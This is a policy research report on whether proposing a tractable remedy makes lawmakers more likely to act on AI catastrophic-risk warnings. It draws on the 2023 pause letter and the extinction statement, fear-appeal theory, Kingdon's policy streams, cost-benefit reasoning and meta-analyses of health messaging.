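# How the perceived tractability of a remedy affects whether policymakers act on AI risk warnings

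## Warnings, remedies and what counts as uptake

Since 2023, scientists and executives who build artificial intelligence have repeatedly warned governments that more capable systems could do catastrophic harm, through misuse or by escaping human control. Some of these warnings propose a measure for governments to take, while others only describe the danger. The difference may matter because lawmakers who hear about a danger also judge whether anyone can do something about it. Two warnings from the spring of 2023 illustrate the two approaches.

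The earlier one was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, at once and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, but the letter did not explain how to verify it. If the labs did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, and systems that followed them would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for other measures, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks, liability for harm and public money for safety research.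 Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, had signed by 29 March.

The later warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was released on 30 May and was one sentence of 22 words. Its signatories declared that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside threats to society like pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no remedy, and the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called only in general terms for guardrails, institutions and global action. The omission was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the short text was meant to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers or how to prevent them. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks did not want to push "a very large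 menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message.

Few people from the leading labs signed the March letter, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the May sentence. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported that OpenAI's Altman had faulted the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, is a clearer case of someone who accepted the danger but rejected the remedy. Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, quoted Hinton calling AI an existential risk and a pause "utterly unrealistic" because, he argued, China would not stop if the United States did. Three weeks later Hinton signed the May sentence, which did not ask for a pause.

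The call for a pause is probably one reason some prominent people did not sign the first warning, but the two texts differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. They were published two months apart by different organisations, and the March letter covered propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control. Hinton still worked at Google in March and, according to Fortune, was holding back from criticising any company until he left. Signatures are also not evidence of what lawmakers did next.

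*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for an MIT course, also suggests that a remedy can help a warning get noticed even when the warning's supporters don't expect the remedy to be adopted. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 people, nearly all of them early signatories of the March letter. Thirty-seven contributed, and 21 of those gave interviews. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. They wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention, and one of them, the technology executive Alessandro Perilli, thought nothing else would have drawn as much attention. The sample is small and includes nobody who refused to sign, so it cannot show how many people the call for a pause put off.

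### The steps of uptake

In this report, a warning is a statement to decision-makers that a serious harm is possible or likely unless something changes. A remedy is the action the warning proposes, from a small reporting rule to a ban. Uptake is what a policymaker does with the warning. It has six steps, and studies of persuasion, opinion and lawmaking tend to measure different ones.

| Step | What the policymaker does | What a researcher can observe |
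|---|---|---|
| Attention | Reads the warning, takes a meeting, calls a hearing | Opened emails, diaries, hearing records |
| Belief | Comes to think the harm serious and likely | Answers to surveys and interviews |
| Public statement | Endorses the warning in public | Speeches, signatures |
| Proposed measure | Puts forward a bill or a draft rule | Bill texts, amendments |
| Adopted measure | Passes or signs it | Statutes, orders |
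| Enforcement | Makes people comply | Budgets, inspections, penalties |

Researchers who study how science reaches government have used a similar scale for decades. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) surveyed 1,129 Canadian social scientists about what had become of their work. Its scale had six stages, each building on the one before: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. The main barrier was at the first stage, between not sending results to practitioners and sending them.

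A similar barrier existed for AI in 2023. An advocate who writes under the name Orpheus, and who then worked with the Center for AI Safety, consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance before approaching the US Congress. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* reports that the vast majority of them had never talked to a congressional staffer. Orpheus then held 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May and June 2023, and found that attention and belief often didn't lead to action. Attention was easy to get. Belief was more common than Orpheus had expected, and staffers often seemed sincerely worried about extinction. But most of the worried ones had no plan to do anything, and were glad that somebody else was working on it. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing legislation or taking a central part in somebody else's. Orpheus counted roughly four staffers who both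 cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to move a bill. These are one advocate's impressions of people whose job includes being polite to visitors, so belief could well have been less common than it seemed.

*Knowledge in process*, an article on how epidemiological research enters local health policy, points out that the ladder treats every higher step as better and has no obvious place for symbolic use, where officials cite research to justify a position they already hold. A senator who wants to restrict chip exports to China for military reasons can likewise quote an AI extinction warning in support, so a bill that follows is weak evidence that the warning persuaded anybody. Policymakers can also skip steps, for instance by voting for a measure as part of a bargain without believing in the risk.

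On this scale, the two warnings of 2023 had different aims. The Center for AI Safety wanted to "open up discussion" and to show how many experts took the worst risks seriously. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, expressed the hope of moving extinction risk into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without ridicule. These aims concern attention and belief, and there are some signs of success. The newsletter issue *AI #14* reported that when a journalist asked about the subject at the White House that week, "no one laughed", which had not been the case before. One member of Congress, Ted Lieu, made a public statement by signing the Center's warning.

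The March signatories had asked for an adopted measure and did not get one, since no leading lab paused. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress on large-scale risks, and emergency meetings at the White House. The hearings and meetings are attention. The tougher draft is a proposed measure, though it changed a bill that already existed. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because the organisers had an interest in linking these events to it and ChatGPT was drawing lawmakers to the subject anyway.

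### Four parts of a tractable remedy

A remedy's tractability consists of at least four properties, though people in policy often treat it as one. The audience's perception of these properties affects uptake, even if that perception is mistaken.

The first two come from research on fear appeals, messages that stress how severe and likely a harm is to move people to act. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) separated response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action would avert or reduce the harm, from self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. A smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer and just as sure that they can't quit. The part of a message that addresses these beliefs is its efficacy message. In the March letter, this was a few lines near the end, where the signatories argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human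 cloning, and could do so again.

Cost is a separate factor, and so is who bears it. A rule can cost the treasury little and the companies it covers a lot. Political feasibility is the chance that a remedy could be adopted given votes, interests and institutions. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, roughly define the feasible as what "we could actually bring about". That leaves open who "we" are, so Jewell and Cherp (2020), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, insist on asking what is feasible, when and where, and for whom. Political feasibility differs from self-efficacy in a legislature, because a member may be able to write and introduce a bill that has no chance of passing.

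A mandatory safety test before release shows how much the parts can differ. A developer would have to check a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at helping to build weapons, and report the results to the government before releasing it. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, suggested a similar requirement in his *Written statement* for a US Senate forum on AI (Bourgon, 2023). Congress would require companies to test for dangerous capabilities and report to the new AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce, which could halt development if the results pointed to a national security emergency.

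This remedy looks doable to a senator. The receiving office had just been created, some companies had adopted voluntary safety policies, and the bill would be short, so self-efficacy is high, at least for writing the rule. Running it is harder, and Bourgon thought that proper federal oversight of AI would require significantly more technical expertise in government. The rule would place a modest burden on the public, but it would delay companies in a race that, on Bourgon's account, they have an almost insurmountable financial incentive to continue.

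Political feasibility in 2023 was moderate. Roose noted that Altman supported government licences for makers of the largest models, and a licence is a heavier burden than a test. But the staffers Orpheus met kept asking how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China.

Response efficacy is the weak point, and it weakens as the harm in the warning gets worse. A test can catch a danger that the testers know to look for, so it is a reasonable answer to a model that would help a criminal, but a much poorer one to a system that escapes control. A test at release also comes late if the danger arises during training or while a company uses the model internally. That may be why Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, asked developers to show that their approach was safe "before training and deploying", in the words of the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists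 from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

Bourgon proposed testing only as an interim measure. He thought the danger called for an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe, with controls on advanced chips to keep everyone else from building it. He called this "a tall order". His testimony thus gave senators one remedy that was easy to adopt but unlikely to be enough, and a much harder one that might be. Which was more tractable depends on whether one means political feasibility or response efficacy. These also affect each other. Hinton's remark about China counts equally against the political feasibility of a pause and its response efficacy, since a pause that only one country observes might reduce the danger very little.

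The problem remains when a warning leaves out the remedy. Witte wrote that when a message has no information about efficacy, people rely on past experience and prior beliefs. A lawmaker who reads the 22-word sentence may therefore imagine a remedy, perhaps a ban that looks impossible or a new agency that looks like overreach, and react to that.

### What the evidence has to settle

Whether a more tractable remedy raises uptake and whether the adopted measures improve safety are separate questions that need different kinds of evidence. If uptake rises, we also need to know at which step and through which of the four parts. A study that finds more belief in a risk among people who read about an easy fix has not shown that any legislature would act. Counting adopted measures can also mislead, because easy remedies are often small. The US executive order of October 2023 required AI developers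 to report the results of safety evaluations. Bourgon pointed out that its wording left unclear whether they had to run any, and that a duty to report without a duty to test gives developers a reason not to test. The order still counts as an adopted measure, one step short of the top of the uptake scale, whatever it did for safety.

Offering a remedy may also change the warning itself. Experts may play down a danger so that it fits a remedy they can defend, or leave the remedy out to keep a coalition together, as Hendrycks did. They may also sign on to a remedy they do not believe in, as many of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents had done. Policymakers who respond differently to two warnings may therefore be responding to different accounts of the risk.

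Much of the relevant research concerns people deciding about their own health. In a typical experiment, Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, gave 153 undergraduate smokers essays that differed in how they described the danger of smoking, the benefit of quitting and the reader's ability to quit, then asked whether they intended to stop. By contrast, a legislator who reads a warning about AI would be acting mostly on other people's behalf and can achieve almost nothing without a majority of colleagues. The legislator's staff also have about a hundred other priorities, by Orpheus's estimate.

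## What the theories predict when a remedy looks weak or costly

The smoking experiments draw on psychological theory about how frightened people respond to advice. Political scientists have a separate account of why governments take up some problems and not others, which doesn't require anyone to be frightened. The other two explanations are a hypothesis about people who dislike the remedy and a simple calculation of costs and benefits. All four predict less action for some kind of unattractive remedy, though not always the same kind. They also differ on how an unattractive remedy affects belief in the risk and on whether a more alarming warning would help.

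### Fear and the remedy

In the 1960s the psychologist Irving Janis treated fear as a drive, an unpleasant state that people want to end. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* (Demirtaş-Madran, 2021) explains that, in this view, following advice brings relief if the advice seems likely to end the fear. If the advice looks useless, people ignore the danger or reject the message. Janis thought too much fear would trigger the same defences, so persuasion would rise with fear up to a point and then fall.

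According to protection motivation theory, which Ronald Rogers published in 1975 and later expanded, the effect of a warning depends more on people's judgements than on how much fear it arouses. A warning changes minds only if people believe that the harm is severe and likely to reach them, that the recommended action works, and that they can carry it out. People who hold all four beliefs become motivated to protect themselves, while others may cope badly, like a heavy drinker who stops going for check-ups. The theory predicts that a lawmaker who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, but thinks the proposed safety test is useless, will have little motivation to push for it.

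Witte developed the extended parallel process model (EPPM) partly to explain what such a person does instead. Witte introduced the model in the 1992 article *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, which aimed to explain why fear appeals fail and specify how threat and efficacy combine.

In the first of two steps, people who receive a warning judge the threat, meaning how severe the harm is and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or remote, the process stops there, however good the remedy is. Witte gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 US health authorities announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap, the problem was fairly easy to fix, and no industry stood to lose. Yet few people responded, because they underestimated how serious radon was and assumed that their own house had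 less of it than average.

If the threat seems real, people then judge efficacy, meaning whether the remedy is effective and within their power. If they think it is both, they turn to danger control and try to reduce the hazard. Otherwise they turn to fear control, which is an attempt to reduce their own distress. They may avoid the subject, deny or play down the harm, or decide that the messenger is manipulating them. On this theory, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

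Witte assumed that people weigh threat against efficacy, and called the level at which threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point. People who trust a remedy completely never reach it, and a scarier message always persuades them more, while people who think the remedy useless reach it at once. The most important case for AI warnings is moderate confidence in a remedy, where raising the threat helps for a while and then backfires. An advocate who moves from warning about AI-assisted fraud to warning about human extinction, while still proposing a reporting rule, could pass the critical point without noticing. But threat and efficacy have no common unit, so it is hard to say beforehand where the point lies and easy to say afterwards that a failed message went past it.

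The theory predicts the most trouble when threat is high and efficacy is low, and catastrophic AI probably falls into that category. Witte suggested the same of hazards that people see as both dreadful and poorly understood, such as radioactive waste and DNA technology. A French poll taken near the Chinon and Civaux nuclear sites after the 1986 Chernobyl accident suggests what people in that position want to know. On average, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened and 43% about prevention and the consequences of exposure. Authorities in European countries had mostly reassured people about the safety of their reactors.

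Researchers have drawn a strong and a weak prediction from this family of theories. The strong one is that a frightening message with no efficacy message backfires, leaving people less willing to act than if they had heard nothing. The weak one is that the message still works, but less well. Practical guides tend to repeat the strong prediction, including *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a summary from ORAU, a US consortium of universities. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) distinguished the two predictions and found support only for the weak one.

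Applying these theories to a legislature takes some stretching. In one of Witte's examples, a person at risk of skin cancer can lower that risk alone by wearing sunscreen, but a senator who votes for an AI bill needs a majority of colleagues to do the same, so low self-efficacy is close to a senator's normal condition. Fear control might mean leaving a briefing unread or calling the people giving the warning hysterical. It might also explain why the worried staffers Orpheus met were content to leave the matter to others. But those staffers could equally have been busy and sensibly dividing the work, and an outside observer can't use the EPPM to tell which.

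### Doubting the problem because of the cure

The EPPM deals with remedies that seem not to work, but a remedy that would work can also cause trouble if people strongly dislike it. Republicans in the United States are more sceptical of climate science than Democrats. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, suggested that this scepticism is often motivated by an aversion to the solutions rather than to the problem itself.

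Disliking a remedy can lead people to doubt the problem it addresses. Suppose a person hears that a problem is serious and knows that the usual remedy is more government regulation, which conflicts with their values. Accepting the problem would make it harder to oppose the regulation, so they find reasons to doubt the evidence. Troy Campbell told Duke Today, in *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem". That seems plausible for AI, where the harm is uncertain and a licensing law would start to cost companies money as soon as it took effect.

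If the hypothesis is right, the effect of a remedy depends on the audience. A free-market conservative would find an AI warning less believable when the proposed remedy was federal licensing than when it was industry standards, even if the evidence of danger were identical. Campbell and Kay proposed that people with other politics would react in the same way, with supporters of gun control doubting claims about crime, and reported support for the idea in four studies on the environment and crime.

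Leaving the remedy out may not avoid the effect either. Campbell and Kay attributed it to the most popularly discussed solutions, and a reader can think of those unprompted.

Campbell and Kay's solution aversion hypothesis and Witte's EPPM make different predictions about strong remedies. For example, if a warning proposes an enforceable worldwide ban on systems above a certain capability, and readers believe the ban would work, the EPPM predicts that they will take the warning more seriously than if it proposed a weak rule. Solution aversion predicts that readers who detest bans will take the warning less seriously when it proposes the ban. A weak rule that offends nobody should not change their belief in the risk.

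A senator who opposes regulation has an incentive to call a danger unproven, whatever the senator privately thinks. Lawmakers' public statements could therefore fit the pattern of solution aversion even if their beliefs have not changed.

### A proposal ready in time

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon spoke to more than 240 people involved in federal policy, mostly in health and transport, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. Kingdon borrowed the garbage can model from an earlier study of how universities and other loosely run organisations make decisions. In this model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for choosing move through an organisation separately, and a decision happens when some of them meet.

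The University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, a page of extracts from Kingdon, explains that people devise solutions out of self-interest, for example to keep a job or enlarge their unit. A remedy may therefore have existed for years before anyone warned of the danger it is now meant to address.

Kingdon reduced the model to three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention, the policy stream holds ideas and worked-out proposals, and the political stream includes elections, interest groups and the national mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, perhaps after a disaster or a change of government, and people have a short time to join the streams. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for those who invest time, money and reputation in joining them.

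A perceived remedy matters most in the policy stream, where specialists propose ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and revise them in response to objections, often for years. *From policy theory to application*, by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, lists four criteria that determine which ideas survive: technical feasibility, fit with accepted values, tolerable cost, and receptive decision-makers. The policy stream is ready if at least one proposal meets all four.

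Unlike the psychological theories, this account treats tractability as a threshold, so making a remedy somewhat weaker or more expensive changes nothing as long as it still meets the four criteria. None of the criteria sets a minimum for how much of the harm a proposal must avert, so a reporting rule could satisfy all of them while doing little about a system that escapes control. The account also allows a warning to lead to a measure other than the one it proposed. For example, lawmakers alarmed by a call for a pause could adopt licences or export controls that somebody else had already drafted.

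A proposal also needs less support to reach the agenda than to be adopted. According to Herweg and colleagues, it can reach the agenda without a majority behind it, as long as one influential politician is willing to build one. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) treats the failure of ideas that had already reached the agenda as a separate puzzle.

Kingdon's framework has little to offer on private belief. It covers whether policymakers regard a condition as something they must deal with, and allows that some problems are large enough to get attention whatever the obstacles. A warning with no workable proposal could be widely believed and get a hearing, then lose its place on the agenda to another issue when the policy window closes.

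An amendment to the framework suggests that policymakers can sometimes act without a ready proposal. Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argue that Kingdon had in mind policymakers with too much information and too many options. They consider the opposite case, such as a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises and nobody knows why, for how long, or which districts are in danger. With no worked-out solution, officials fall back on rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle, which favours restricting something that may do serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. Their choice of rule depends on their values, national culture and the situation. AI in 2023 arguably presented similar uncertainty, and a moratorium is a precautionary remedy. But the city's officials had seen the water rise, and Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect a poorly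 understood problem to stay among specialists unless there is a striking event or somebody makes the issue prominent. Their argument is theoretical, and they leave its hypotheses for others to test.

The framework has a similar weakness. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles that cited it between 2014 and 2022, but only 334 had abstracts indicating that they applied, tested or examined it. They also acknowledge complaints that researchers use its terms loosely. Most applications concern agendas that did change. When a law has passed, researchers can usually find that its proposal was feasible and its cost tolerable, but they also need to study failures to learn whether feasibility and cost made the difference.

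### When holding back is reasonable

A lawmaker who does nothing about a warning may be in denial, or may have done the sums. A plain cost-benefit rule helps to separate the two. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *L* the loss if it happens, *e* the share of that loss that the remedy would avert, and *c* the remedy's cost. The expected benefit is p × e × L, so it is worth acting if

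p × e × L > c.

Witte noted that risk experts commonly define a risk as probability times severity, which is p × L here. A warning without a remedy gives the audience only that product and leaves them to guess *e* and *c*.

The rule also implies that acting becomes worthwhile at a probability of c / (e × L). If the loss is 1,000 and the cost is 10, in the same unit, that probability is 0.01 / e.

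| Share of the loss averted (e) | Loss averted if the harm was coming | Probability needed at a cost of 10 | Probability needed at a cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 200%, so never | 400%, so never |

Even a lawmaker certain of the catastrophe should reject the remedy in the bottom row, because it costs 10 and saves 5. Two lawmakers who agree that the probability is 5% can still vote differently on a safety test if one thinks it would avert half the loss and the other thinks a twentieth. More evidence about the danger would not settle their disagreement unless it pushed the probability past 20%.

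People who warn of extinction can reply that the loss, L, is far larger than 1,000. At a loss of 1,000,000, the remedy in the bottom row is worth its cost once the probability passes 0.2%. The arithmetic is right, but the same reasoning would justify every weak remedy for every vast catastrophe, and a legislature has to choose among them. Lawmakers may also count much less than the full loss. Herweg and colleagues expect policymakers to give their scarce attention mainly to conditions that threaten their re-election, and a catastrophe that may come in fifteen years seldom does.

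The rule so far assumes that deciding to act is enough, which is true of a smoker and false of a senator. Let *q* be the chance that the measure passes and *k* the effort of pushing it, in staff time and favours. The effort is spent either way, while the benefit and cost of the remedy arrive only if the measure passes. It is worth pushing if

q × (p × e × L − c) > k.

With a probability of 5%, a remedy that averts half the loss, and the same L and c, the part in brackets is 25 − 10 = 15. Suppose the lawmaker counts the effort of pushing for the measure as a loss of 5. If the measure has a 20% chance of passing, the expected gain is 3, which is less than the effort, so the lawmaker should not pursue it. At 50% the expected gain is 7.5, so the lawmaker should. Only the chance of passing differs between the two cases, and the break-even chance is one in three.

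A better chance of passing can partly make up for a weaker remedy. A remedy with a 50% chance of passing must avert more than 40% of the loss to be worth the effort, and one with a 20% chance must avert more than 70%. Senators faced something like this trade-off in Bourgon's two proposals. A stronger warning can also make up for a low chance of passing. If the probability of harm rises from 5% to 10%, the measure with a 20% chance of passing yields an expected gain of 8 and becomes worth pushing. Here the rule contradicts the EPPM, in which a rising threat and an unchanged remedy can lead to denial.

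Lawmakers' beliefs can affect *q* itself. Each lawmaker estimates it partly from what the others seem ready to do, so a measure can stay hopeless because everyone thinks it is. A long list of respected signatories may change those estimates without giving anyone new information about the danger.

Only p describes how likely the danger is. The other terms concern how large it is and what to do about it, so a lawmaker may be rational to ignore a warning because no good fix exists, but not to disbelieve it for that reason. Campbell told Duke Today that, logically, a proposed solution should not influence belief in the problem. It can also be rational for a busy office not to estimate the probability at all, if even a certain danger would not justify the only remedy on offer. Its staff might then answer "not a serious risk" in a survey without having looked into the question.

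A remedy can still legitimately affect belief in a warning when it is evidence about the person proposing it. If a company's chief executive warns of disaster and asks for licences that would burden smaller rivals, listeners have some reason to trust the warning less. Someone who predicts extinction but asks only for a reporting rule may also seem less than convinced. But a listener's dislike of licences is not evidence about the danger itself.

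The lack of a good remedy can also be a reason to fund research. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a harm that would cause a loss of 1,000, and the best remedy today costs 10 and averts only 5% of the loss. Its expected benefit is 2.5, so it isn't worth using now. But suppose research costing 1 has a one-in-five chance of finding a remedy that averts half the loss, also at a cost of 10. That remedy would have an expected benefit of 25, or 15 after subtracting its cost, so the research is worth 3 on average, three times what it costs.

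Monitoring can be worthwhile even if the remedy never improves. A 5% risk might combine a 90% chance that there is no danger with a 10% chance that the probability of harm is 50%. In the bad case, using the weak remedy brings a net gain of 25 − 10 = 15. Since that case has a 10% chance of being true, finding out which case holds is worth up to 1.5. This calculation leaves out politics and assumes that somebody can find the answer before the harm occurs. Hemesath and Wenzelburger distinguish gaps in knowledge, which research can narrow, from the unpredictability of complex systems, which it cannot remove, and AI risk probably involves both.

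A legislature might also fund research to avoid an uncomfortable subject, so a cost-benefit calculation and the extended parallel process model (EPPM) can predict the same vote. One sign that the legislature is serious would be stating in advance which finding would trigger the next measure.

The accounts differ most in what they predict for belief:

| Account | Belief, if the remedy looks weaker | Action, if the remedy looks weaker | Belief, if the remedy looks costlier or more objectionable | Action, if the remedy looks costlier or more objectionable |
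|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection motivation theory | Little direct effect | Falls | Little direct effect | Falls if people doubt they can carry it out |
| EPPM | Falls through denial, once threat outweighs efficacy | Falls, and avoidance takes its place | Falls only if the cost makes the remedy seem out of reach | Falls under the same condition |
| Solution aversion | No change | No prediction | Falls among people who dislike the remedy | Falls among the same people |
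| Kingdon's streams | No prediction; the problem may still get attention | Stalls if the remedy no longer seems workable and no other proposal is ready | No prediction | Stalls if the cost is intolerable or the values clash, and no other proposal is ready |
| Cost-benefit rule | No change | Stops once the expected gain no longer covers the effort; research or monitoring may still pay | No change | Stops at the same point |

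## Experiments on fear and efficacy messages in health and climate

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly on students and mostly about health. Their experiments help decide between the strong prediction, that a warning with no workable remedy backfires, and the weak one, that it only persuades less. Individual experiments have supported both predictions, so the debate has moved to meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments.

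A meta-analysis usually reports an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. A *d* of 0 means the message made no difference, and a negative *d* means it made people less persuaded. A *d* of 0.29, which is typical in this research, means the average person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of those who didn't, if scores follow a bell curve.

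### What the averages show

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. Strong fear with a strong efficacy message changed behaviour most, while strong fear with a weak efficacy message produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the subject. Telling readers that the remedy works and telling them that they can carry it out each helped separately. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, later converted Witte and Allen's figures to *d*. Statements that the remedy works raised intentions by 0.34 across 24 studies and behaviour by 0.26 across 12. Statements that the reader can carry it out had nearly identical effects.

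Witte and Allen concluded from their meta-analysis that fear appeals "work only when accompanied by" efficacy messages. That goes further than their results, because people can become more defensive and still be somewhat persuaded. Tannenbaum and colleagues read the meta-analysis as supporting only the weaker prediction that fear appeals work better with efficacy messages than without them.

The best evidence for the strong prediction comes from *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), which re-examined the studies in earlier meta-analyses and added some new ones. It kept only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, so that different groups saw each combination of high or low threat and strong or weak remedy. The experiments also had to measure what people did, since people often fail to do what they intend. Only six studies qualified. In these, threat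 changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and efficacy changed it only when threat was high. When efficacy was low, threat made behaviour worse, though the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

Tannenbaum and colleagues were much less selective. They included any experiment that compared a message designed to frighten people with a milder message or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Of 430 reports, 127 qualified, supplying 248 separate samples with 27,372 people. The average effect was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), and the effect was about twice as large when the message included an efficacy statement.

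Bigsby and Albarracín started from the same list of studies but counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. Across 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, they found an average effect of 0.31. Their own search added only 15 comparisons, so the two large meta-analyses overlap heavily and the second does little to confirm the first. But the second sorts the messages more finely, separating response efficacy from self-efficacy, and messages that didn't mention the remedy's merits from messages that criticised it. One experiment on HIV, for example, told some readers that using a condom can prevent infection and others that infection is possible even with a condom.

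In the table, each effect is that of a frightening message compared with a milder one or none.

| Meta-analysis | Content of the frightening message | Samples or comparisons | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Any efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | No efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | The remedy works | 81 | 0.35 |
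| Bigsby and Albarracín | Nothing on whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | The remedy works poorly | 17 | 0.23 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | The reader can carry it out | 44 | 0.29 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Nothing on whether the reader can | 104 | 0.31 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Carrying it out is hard | 10 | 0.09 |

None of the effects is negative, though the last is too small to distinguish from zero. Telling people that the remedy works roughly doubled the effect, but telling them that they could carry it out did not increase it further.

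The second result is less certain than the first, because two thirds of the comparisons had no self-efficacy information and only one study varied it independently of response efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín also cite an earlier meta-analysis that grouped studies by what people came to believe, whatever the message contained. Interventions that raised both self-efficacy and response efficacy had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for those that raised only response efficacy. So self-efficacy may matter a good deal, but a reassuring sentence in a leaflet may be a poor way to raise it.

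Experiments that randomly assigned the efficacy message itself give a cleaner test. Bigsby and Albarracín found 15 such papers, with 19 comparisons and 2,166 people. Among people who had all seen a frightening message, a favourable account of the remedy raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79 compared with no account or an unfavourable one, far more than the gap of 0.17 in the table. This may be partly because some comparison groups read that the remedy was poor, and small studies also tend to exaggerate effects.

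### Does fear backfire?

In 2018 Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues argued that fear appeals usually fail to change health behaviour. One of seven published replies, Malouff's *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour* (2018), reduced their case to the claims that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals working on people without high self-efficacy and that smokers have little self-efficacy for quitting. Albarracín, who worked on both large meta-analyses, also replied, maintaining that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments.

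The two sides mostly agree about practice. Both expect a frightening message to do little for people who doubt they can act, unless something also raises their confidence. Defenders of pictorial warnings on cigarette packs accepted that the pictures would probably work better with a message that smokers are able to quit. The two sides disagree about whether the frightening message alone does harm, and about what would count as evidence of harm.

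The evidence on each side has a weakness. The harm found at low efficacy comes from only six studies and could be chance. Tannenbaum and colleagues have 154 samples with no efficacy statement, but people who receive a message without one may already be confident that they can deal with the threat. Students who read a frightening leaflet about tetanus may already believe that the vaccine works and know where to get it, so the leaflet will probably persuade them even if it mentions neither point. That result doesn't help much in predicting how a smoker who has tried to quit five times will react. A legislator hearing for the first time about AI systems escaping human control is probably closer to the smoker, because the legislator has no tested remedy to rely on.

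Messages that were negative about the remedy are closer to the disputed case. On average they did not backfire, as they should have if frightened people who see no way out turn to denial. But only 17 comparisons tested messages that cast doubt on whether the remedy works, and only 10 tested messages that stressed how hard the remedy was. Bigsby and Albarracín wanted more research before drawing conclusions from them.

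*Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot* (2019) is another of the rare experiments that Peters and colleagues would have accepted. College students read one of four messages about influenza, combining high or low threat with high or low efficacy. Students given the more threatening message were more afraid, and those given the stronger efficacy message were more confident both in the vaccine and in their ability to get it. The stronger efficacy message also improved attitudes and intentions. The more threatening message improved neither, and the effect of efficacy on them did not depend on the level of threat. Thirty days later, neither threat nor efficacy had affected whether students got vaccinated. These results count against the strong prediction, which requires threat to do harm when efficacy is low. They also fit poorly with the EPPM more generally, and with the hope that a good message will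 by itself lead to action.

Other vaccination research is just as discouraging about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people who saw a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal were vaccinated at the same rate as people who saw one without it.

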